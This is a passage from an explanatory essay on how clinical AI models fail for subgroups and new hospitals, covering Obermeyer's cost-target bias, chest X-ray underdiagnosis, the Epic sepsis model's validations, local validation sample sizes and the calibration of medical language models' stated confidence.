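| Low cut-off | 100 | 5 | 105 | 150 |
| Separate cut-off for each type | 40 | 5 | 45 | 90 |

If the model must use one cut-off for everybody, ordinary training selects the high one, which is correct for 96% of the common patients and 60% of the rare ones. If the developers count each rare patient ten times (any weight above four would have the same effect), training selects the low one. The model is then correct for 90% of the rare patients, with 15 fewer errors among them but 60 more among the common patients.

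Azhir and colleagues recognize this drawback and call the extreme version a "reverse" fallacy. They would require performance on common cases to stay above a set baseline. They want clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists to choose the baseline and the weight together. This seems right, since whether 15 errors of one kind are worse than 60 of another depends on how the errors affect patients.

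The last row of the table shows a limit to their argument. If the model also has a measurement that identifies each patient's type, it can use a separate cut-off for each type, and ordinary training selects this option because it produces the fewest errors. In this example, frequency weighting harms patients of the rare type only if the model can't treat the two types differently.

Azhir and colleagues claim that the influence of rare cases on training is at most π/(1 − π) times that of common cases, where π is the share of cases that are rare. If 1% of cases are rare, that limit is about a hundredth. They state the inequality without deriving it, and it can't hold throughout training. A training program changes the model in small steps, each of which reduces the average error. The inequality is roughly right at the start, when the model is about equally wrong about everyone. But training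 settles only when no small change would reduce the average error further. At that point the influences of rare and common cases must cancel out, so they are either equally strong or both zero. Training therefore doesn't ignore rare cases, but it leaves errors among them uncorrected when fixing them would add more errors among common cases than it removed.

One of their clinical examples also seems to have a different cause. About 10–15% of Western patients with the most common kind of lung cancer have a mutation in the EGFR gene. Nearly 70% of these patients respond to certain drugs, compared with 10% of unselected patients. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, perhaps 120 would have the mutation and 84 of those would respond. That is a strong signal if the records include the mutation, but if they don't, no weighting can help the model find these patients.

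A real shortage of cases is harder to fix. If one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, a dataset of 20,000 contains about 20 of them. Counting each of them ten times gives those 20 more influence, but it adds no information about how the disease looks in anyone else, and the model may memorize them. Azhir and colleagues ran no experiment, so we don't know how much their weighting would improve predictions for rare cases or worsen them for common ones.

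### A target that measures the wrong thing

A model can do worse for a group, even with plenty of data on that group, if it is trained to predict the wrong outcome. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, without race as an input.

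The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital with their later costs and health. The cost predictions were about right for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as poverty and distrust of the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this difference, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

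The algorithm was already close to calibrated for both Black and White patients on the outcome it predicted, so multicalibration by race would not have helped much. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

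Doctors did little to correct the scores. They decided whether to enrol patients who scored above the middle of the range but below the automatic threshold. Of the patients enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the program had taken the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

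### Faulty instruments and hidden subtypes

*Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* lists measurement error as a source of bias in health records, along with unrepresentative samples and unequal access to care. Some instruments are less accurate for some groups of people. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. A model that uses this reading may underestimate how ill those patients are. If doctors also used the oximeter to decide who counted as ill, the recorded diagnoses would contain the same error, and a test against those records could entirely miss the model's lower accuracy for these patients.

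A single label can also cover several subtypes that nobody recorded separately. A model may then do well on the common subtypes and badly on a rare one, which researchers call *hidden stratification*. Azhir and colleagues give the example of giant cell myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart that can look like ordinary heart failure but needs prompt treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system. Suppose a hospital's records label 1,000 patients "heart failure", of whom 980 have ordinary heart failure and 20 have giant cell myocarditis. A model that detects 95% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the myocarditis cases has an overall sensitivity of 93.9%. The hospital can't calculate the gap between the two groups until someone goes back through the records and separates them.

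### Chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on three public collections of American chest X-rays, separately and combined, with about 707,000 images in total. They measured the *underdiagnosis rate*, the share of ill patients whom the model labels as having no disease. On the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

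These results are hard to explain by rarity alone. Women make up 48% of the Boston images, and when the researchers combined characteristics, the models did not consistently do worst on the smallest groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' written reports. The labels may include the software's errors and omit diagnoses that doctors missed. Hidden subtypes may also contribute. The ill patients whom the models wrongly cleared were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs.

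The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, so the models leaned towards calling these patients healthy and were not simply worse at reading their X-rays. A developer could offset this by using a different cut-off for each group, but hospitals would then need to know every patient's group, and the number of cut-offs would multiply with each added characteristic. Making both kinds of error equal across groups could also require deliberately worse predictions for some patients.

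Newer models learn from images and their accompanying reports, without disease labels, so in theory they could inherit less bias from human labelling. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images from Stanford that three radiologists had also read, the model did at least as well as the radiologists on the three conditions in the main comparison. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did, especially between White men and Black women.

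The comparison with radiologists includes few Black patients, who account for about 5% of the images in the full Stanford dataset. If the 666 images in the comparison have the same mix, about 36 show Black patients and perhaps 15 show Black women, not all of whom had the disease. The evidence for the model's own gaps between groups is stronger. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On 39,053 Spanish images, its rates for men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings.

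Yang and colleagues also found that the model's internal data reveal a patient's race far better than radiologists can judge it from the X-ray. This might explain the gaps, but it doesn't prove that the model uses race in its diagnoses.

### Language models

*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a systematic review that found demographic disparities in the large majority of text-only medical language models tested. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for such disparities. They made eight versions of each of 286 published radiology cases, varying only the patient's stated race and sex. Each model received the patient's history with either the images or a written description of them, under three prompts.

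Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases, and that telling a model to reason step by step may reduce them. Their results only weakly support these conclusions. Of 288 comparisons between groups, 14 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. GPT-5's accuracy with written findings stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% whatever the prompt and the patient's stated race and sex.

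Changing "White" to "Black" in a description shows only whether the word affects the diagnosis. The experiment can't show whether a model does worse with actual Black patients, whose records may be less complete or whose disease may look different on a scan.

### Comparing the model with the doctor within a group

To decide whether to use the model for a member of the group, a doctor needs to know how it compares, on patients from that group, with whoever would otherwise decide. Even a large, well-measured gap doesn't show that she should ignore the model. The invented figures below show two ways a model could have a wider gap than radiologists, as CheXzero did.

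| | Disease missed, White men | Disease missed, Black women | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Radiologists, scenario A | 25% | 28% | 3 |
| Radiologists, scenario B | 12% | 15% | 3 |

In scenario A, the model misses less disease among Black women than the radiologists do, even though it has a wider gap between groups. A hospital that chose the radiologists for their smaller gap would miss eight more cases in every hundred ill Black women. In scenario B, the radiologists are better for Black women and the model is better for White men. The size of the gap is a good reason to improve the model in both scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the model or the radiologists should read a Black woman's images today.

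Doctors working without AI can also be less accurate for some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in white ones. The model and the usual method can also err in opposite directions. The algorithm in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalized groups, while the existing diagnostic measures systematically overdiagnosed children. The choice between them then depends partly on whether a missed diagnosis or a false one does more harm.

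Some systems withhold a prediction when the model is very uncertain and leave the decision to a person. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that uncertain predictions are concentrated in under-represented groups. They argue that withholding these predictions assumes, often without good reason, that people do better without the model.

Studies seldom report how a model compares with existing practice within each group. Nobody seems to have counted how often they do, but *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a review, found that few studies of automated autism tools compare them with the conventional standard in the populations where clinicians would use them. Sargeant and colleagues say that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone within groups. Yang and colleagues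 had radiologists and a model read the same images, which is the right design, but their main results give the size of the gap between groups for the radiologists and for the model, not the error rates of each within each group.

A patient also belongs to many groups. On the Boston X-rays, CheXzero missed disease more often in women than in men, but much less often in patients over 80 than in young adults. For a woman of 85, there is reason to trust a clear result less than average because of her sex, and more because of her age. The rate for women over 80 is a better guide than either group's rate alone, but she may also be Black or have had part of a lung removed, so it is still unclear which group's rate to use (the reference class problem).

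As in the mammogram example, a patient who has a clear result needs a different figure, the chance that she is ill anyway. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that this chance tended to be lower for women and younger people, although the models missed more of the disease in both groups. It was lower because fewer people in those groups were ill.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill. The model misses 60 of them (10%) and correctly clears 300 of the 400 healthy ones, so 60 of the 360 people with a clear result are ill, or 17%. Of 1,000 younger patients, 100 are ill. The model misses 30 of them (30%) and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones, so 30 of the 840 people with a clear result are ill, or under 4%. The model is three times as likely to miss an ill younger patient as an ill older one, but its clear results are much more reliable for younger patients.

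### A measured deficit and missing evidence

A model has a *measured deficit* for a group when researchers have tested it on enough members to show that it performs worse for them. Evidence is *missing* when they have tested it on too few members to tell, or on none. A doctor has quite different information in these two situations, although people often say in both that a model "may not work" for a group.

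In the smallest of the three American X-ray collections, unlike the others, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. But the researchers had only 37 usable test images for the over-80s. If the measured rate in a sample that size were 30%, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so the apparent deficit could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 images. For groups with 15 or fewer members, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues sensibly reported no rate at all. A missing rate is not evidence that there is no gap, or that the model fails for these patients.

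When tests show that the model is less accurate for a group, the doctor knows roughly how often it is wrong for patients like hers and can compare this with her own record, if she has one. The hospital can also look for the cause and perhaps correct the target or the cut-off. If there is too little evidence to tell how accurate the model is for the group, there is no known error to correct, and the main remedy is to test it on more members of the group. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Ewert v. Canada*, about risk assessments of Indigenous prisoners, depended on this kind of missing evidence.

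Collecting the evidence can take a long time. A hospital that sees two ill patients from a small group each month would need more than 13 years to see 320 of them. For many groups, the only practical source of evidence is data pooled from several hospitals, whose patients and equipment may differ from those where the doctor works.

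## When the place of use differs from the place of testing

A doctor usually uses a model in a later year and at a different hospital from the ones where its developers tested it, so her patients may differ from those in the tests. This difference is called distribution shift. Unlike a subgroup gap, it can make the model less accurate for everyone at the hospital, including the most typical patients. A model has *local validity* if it performs as claimed for the site, period and kind of person in question.

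### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the information the model is given about a person, such as her age and blood results, and y the outcome, such as whether she has a disease. P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a person with inputs x.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The new hospital has a different mix of patients, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals. In the example of a thousand patients, the model's 5-point lead depended on only 10% of the patients being atypical. At a hospital where half are atypical, the model would diagnose about 77% of patients correctly and the doctor about 83%, even though each is as accurate as before on both types of patient.

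The new inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, mention a Google program for detecting diabetic eye disease that performed poorly in badly lit clinics in Thailand. They also cite a review of 82 studies comparing deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Only 20 tested the program on an external group of patients.

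In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The proportion of patients who are ill differs between the two hospitals, but ill patients look the same at both, and so do healthy ones.

In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes because the inputs mean something different, which can happen even if P(x) and P(y) stay the same. For example, if two hospitals measure tumour size differently, "40 millimetres" can imply a different risk at each. Barreñada and colleagues recommend standard definitions, which specialists in ovarian tumours already have.

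### The same test where the disease is rarer

Label shift also changes P(y|x), but a hospital can calculate the change. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers tried it at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the disease. A family practice now uses the test, and 2% of its patients have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic (20% ill) | Family practice (2% ill) |
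|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 180 | 18 |
| Ill, negative result | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, positive result | 80 | 98 |
| Healthy, negative result | 720 | 882 |
| All results that are right | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (15.5%) |
| Negative results that are right | 720 of 740 (97.3%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so it is 90% accurate at any prevalence, and therefore in both places. But a doctor who learned at the clinic to act on positive results would be wrong about more than four in five of the patients she acted on at the practice, and the practice would not detect this by checking only the test's accuracy.

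If only the prevalence differs, she can correct for it. A positive result is nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones (90% versus 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. At the clinic, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. At the practice, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, or 15.5%.

This correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which may well be false. Patients often see a family doctor earlier in an illness, when there is less for a test to detect. The practice would need results for its own patients to check the assumption.

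### A model that relies on doctors' suspicions

Hospital records describe how ill a patient is and what the staff did about it. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood test for lactate. A model can learn that patients who have this test ordered often have sepsis. Its accuracy then depends partly on how often the doctors' suspicions are right, which differs between hospitals.

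In the preprint *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) work through an invented example with two groups of clinicians. Half of each group's patients are ill, and both groups take some action, such as ordering a test, for half of their patients. The action matches the patient's condition 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A model that predicts illness can see whether the clinician acted but not which group she belongs to, and it has no other useful input. If the training data contain equal numbers of patients from each group, the action matches the patient's condition 75% of the time overall, so the model learns to give a risk of 75% when the clinician acts and 25% when she doesn't.

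| | More reliable clinicians | Less reliable clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model's risk when the clinician acts | 75% | 75% |
| Patients who are ill when the clinician acts | 90% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |

The model is calibrated on its training data, but its predictions are 15 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. If a hospital employs only clinicians like those in the second group, the model's accuracy there falls from 75% to 60%. Its Brier score is then worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a risk of 50%. This is pure concept shift, since clinicians act for half the patients and half the patients are ill in both groups. A hospital that monitored only how often its staff ordered the test would not detect the shift.

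These numbers show that the problem is possible, but they don't measure how common or large it is. If it occurs, it is serious for a hospital that buys a model to compensate for inexperienced staff, because the model would be least accurate where the staff are also least accurate.

The preprint also describes an extreme case in which clinicians identify every ill patient at hour one and order a test, and the model raises an alert at hour two based on that order. The model has a perfect AUROC of 1, and its alerts come before the hospital records the illness. But the clinicians knew an hour earlier, so a doctor who deferred to the model would be relying on her own earlier judgement.

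Some evidence suggests that real models could work this way. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models did nearly as well as published models with access to the full record.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

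More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

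When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but a doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been relying on a model that missed two-thirds of cases. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. These patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, are the best measure of what the model could have added to the doctors' own judgement.

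Distribution shift doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. But a doctor needs a warning before she has acted, so the Michigan figure is more useful to her, whatever caused the gap.

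A later study of about 77,000 adults at Michigan shows how much the timing of predictions matters. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, as University of Michigan (2024) reports. Yang, Jiao and colleagues report that it was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment were also removed. They caution that removing predictions also changes which patients remain and how far ahead the model must predict, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on doctors' judgement. Still, all three figures describe the same model at the same hospital, so a hospital can't say whether a model is locally valid until it has decided when staff will use the score.

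Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in a 2023 study. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of cases), and 0.72 at the two with the least (4% and 4.8%). Label shift alone can't explain this, because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models might be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill.

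Across the three studies in their analysis, Patel and colleagues calculate a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below Epic's range. Some of Epic's other tools held up better. Its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 average of Epic's own figures. Its end-of-life index had 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. But a pooled figure is an average over hospitals and may not hold at a particular hospital, just as a model's average accuracy may not hold for a particular patient. The deterioration index matched Epic's figures overall, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

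### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which combines many decision trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and each hospital trains it further on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

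| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the new version did about as well elsewhere as its developer claimed, and sometimes better. It beat the first version at every site. When the researchers moved the cut-off time back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, although unrecorded suspicions could still have influenced the inputs.

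The differences between sites are still large enough to mislead a doctor who moves from one to another. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Catching 60% there requires a threshold as low as 14. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, has the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient there is less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, mainly because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have it.

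Hospital routines can also affect which patients a published accuracy figure covers. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit unless the patient's blood count has come back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The study excluded these patients, so the published AUROC does not measure the model's accuracy for them.

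Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test the new version without local training because all four systems had trained it locally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that training. They also did not measure whether the model saves lives. Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organizations, each of which may run several hospitals, were still using the first. A doctor who reads that "the Epic Sepsis Model" works well has to find out which version her hospital uses.

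### What local validation takes

A *local validation* study measures a model's performance on the user's own cases. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on how common the disease is among them. If a model's sensitivity is p and the study includes n people with the disease, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points, a hospital needs about 139 people with the disease. That means including about 6,950 patients if 2% of them have the disease, or 695 if 20% do.

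A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year can collect data on 6,950 patients in about four months. A clinician who uses the model on 500 patients a year would need nearly 14 years. About 10 of her patients each year have the disease. If the model catches 9 of the 10 in her first year, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, so she can't tell from her own patients whether the model is excellent or misses over 40% of cases.

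Deciding who was ill is often harder than counting patients. The hospital has to check patients the model cleared as well as those it flagged, or it won't find the cases the model missed. Automated checks also miss cases. The Sepsis-3 criteria in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study require a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having sepsis, and if the model missed it too, the study counts the model as correct.

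A hospital can run the model silently on live patients before staff see any scores. Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend this because it shows whether the inputs arrive in time and how often they are missing, without alerts affecting anyone's treatment. The hospital can then choose an alert score that suits its own patients and estimate the workload. Version 2's figures depend heavily on what counts as a useful alert. If an alert must come within the 12 hours before sepsis begins, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught. If sepsis can begin at any later point in the stay, they would have to deal with 4 to 8.

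### How many hospitals do it

The best recent figures come from a survey of American hospitals analysed by ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

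Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports an earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive AI models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. ASTP puts the 2023 share at 80% if evaluating a few models is enough, and 61% is close to its 2023 figure for hospitals that evaluated all or most of them. The 61% and 82% figures therefore don't show a jump in one year.

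These figures probably overstate how common local validation is. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and hospitals that neglect their models may be less likely to answer. Of the respondents using predictive AI, 15% said they didn't know whether anyone had evaluated its accuracy. The published results also don't show how large the evaluations were, so a hospital that reviewed 50 charts may count the same as one that followed 7,000 patients.

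Large hospitals and those belonging to a health system were more likely to evaluate their models locally. Healthcare Dive reports the same of hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models. Small hospitals have less money for such a study and take longer to see enough patients. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need about seven years to reach 6,950. Pooling data with nearby hospitals would be quicker, but results in the nine-hospital sepsis study differed widely even within one network.

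### Repeating the study

A hospital's patients, staff and equipment change, so a model's test result from four years ago may no longer hold. In 2023 Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from somewhere other than where it was built. This seems right for a hospital deciding whether to keep using a model, although a good external study can still help it choose which model to try first.

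How often a hospital can usefully repeat the study depends on its size. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and a 2% prevalence sees about 100 patients with the disease each quarter, enough to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about 6 points. A drop to 80% would probably show up within two or three quarters. Measuring to within 3 points takes about 385 patients with the disease. This hospital would need nearly a year to admit that many, and by then the model or the patients may have changed again.

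Using a model also changes the data that the hospital later tests it on. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20 of them. The records then show only 20 of the 100 deteriorating, so 20% of the flags appear correct instead of 40%. Using a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis and so make the alert look correct.

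Wong, Currey and colleagues discuss this second effect as a possible bias in their study. They think the bias was limited, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the four systems introduced the new version, and an older version had already been sending alerts. They add that the problem has no standard solution. A hospital could hide the scores for a random sample of patients, but it may be unwilling to if it believes the alerts help.

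General-purpose language models are harder to keep validated, because the company that runs one can replace it with a new version at any time. A study that took four months to enroll its patients may describe a model that no longer exists. The hospital can stay on a fixed version if the company allows it. The hospital can also keep a set of past cases with confirmed diagnoses and run every new version on them before staff use it.

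Such a set doesn't have to match the hospital's real mix of patients. With 139 ill and 139 healthy patients, the hospital could measure both sensitivity and specificity to within about 5 percentage points if each is near 90%. But at 2% prevalence, a specificity between 85% and 95% means that between 11% and 27% of positive results would be correct. With about 3,460 healthy patients, the hospital could narrow this range to between 14% and 17%. The hospital would also have to keep the set private, since a model trained on the cases could score well by having memorized them, and add new cases as its patients changed. A set made for one task, such as reading chest X-rays, can't show whether the same language model is reliable when a doctor asks it about drug doses.

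## What a model can report about its reliability in the case at hand

A clinician who sees 500 patients a year may need over a decade to measure a model's sensitivity on her own cases. She would need that study less if each output came with an indication of how reliable it was for that patient. The four main ways to provide this are to give a probability with the answer, list several possible answers instead of one, flag patients who are unlike the training data, or withhold the output when uncertainty is too high. All four distinguish between patients, which average accuracy can't do. But researchers can only check these signals by counting how often they were right for many past patients, so evaluating them still depends on averages.

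### The stated probability

A typical diagnostic model takes the patient's data and computes a probability for each condition. If the model is calibrated, a doctor can rely more on a diagnosis at 80% than on one at 55%.

Language models can provide two such figures. They produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every token that could come next, so the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Doctors using a chatbot normally can't see these internal probabilities. They can ask it how sure it is, but it generates the number in its reply as text, and that number may differ from the internal probability.

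In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

The researchers then calculated the *expected calibration error*. They sorted the answers into buckets by stated confidence, found the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bucket, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket. Suppose a model is right on 72 of 80 answers given with 95% confidence, and on 11 of 20 given with 70% confidence. The gaps are 5 and 15 points, and the calibration error is 7 points.

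| Model | Right answers | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |

Averaged over the six models, the error ranged from 4.1 points for questions on skin disease to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of this error is due to chance, since with only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would typically show an error of 2 points or more. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 4 and 14 points, but Boie and colleagues did not control for how hard the questions were.

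A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful if every answer gets the same figure, as with the model that gave every woman in the mammogram example a risk of 1%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering outside medicine, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more and were close to its actual accuracy in the same condition.

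The choice of model therefore matters, and accuracy is a poor basis for choosing. On the 200 general questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated. Two models got better Brier scores than the human tester, while several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their actual chance of being right.

A model diagnosing a patient has no short list of possible answers to choose from. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three cheaper models photographs that people had submitted of their own skin, from 78 cases. The models returned up to three diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The ratings were too high compared with how often dermatologists agreed with the diagnoses, and they had almost no relation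 to how difficult the case was. The cases were harder than average, and the diagnoses were judged against other dermatologists' opinions, not confirmed diagnoses, so the degree of overconfidence may differ in a clinic. But a doctor can't use the ratings to spot hard cases if they aren't lower on those cases. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found much the same in older models that explained radiology findings to patients, where the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.12.

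A model's internal probabilities are somewhat better than its stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 American exam questions, and the internal probabilities had a better Brier score for every model. For GPT-4o the improvement was small, from 0.10 to 0.09.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models' confidence when something about the case is wrong. The researchers first added warnings to 500 MedMCQA questions, such as a warning that there might not be enough information to diagnose with certainty. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers regard as a failure. But accuracy barely changed either, because the questions were the same. GPT-5 was right on 83% of the original questions with an average confidence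 of 81%, so lowering its confidence in response to the warnings would have made it less calibrated.

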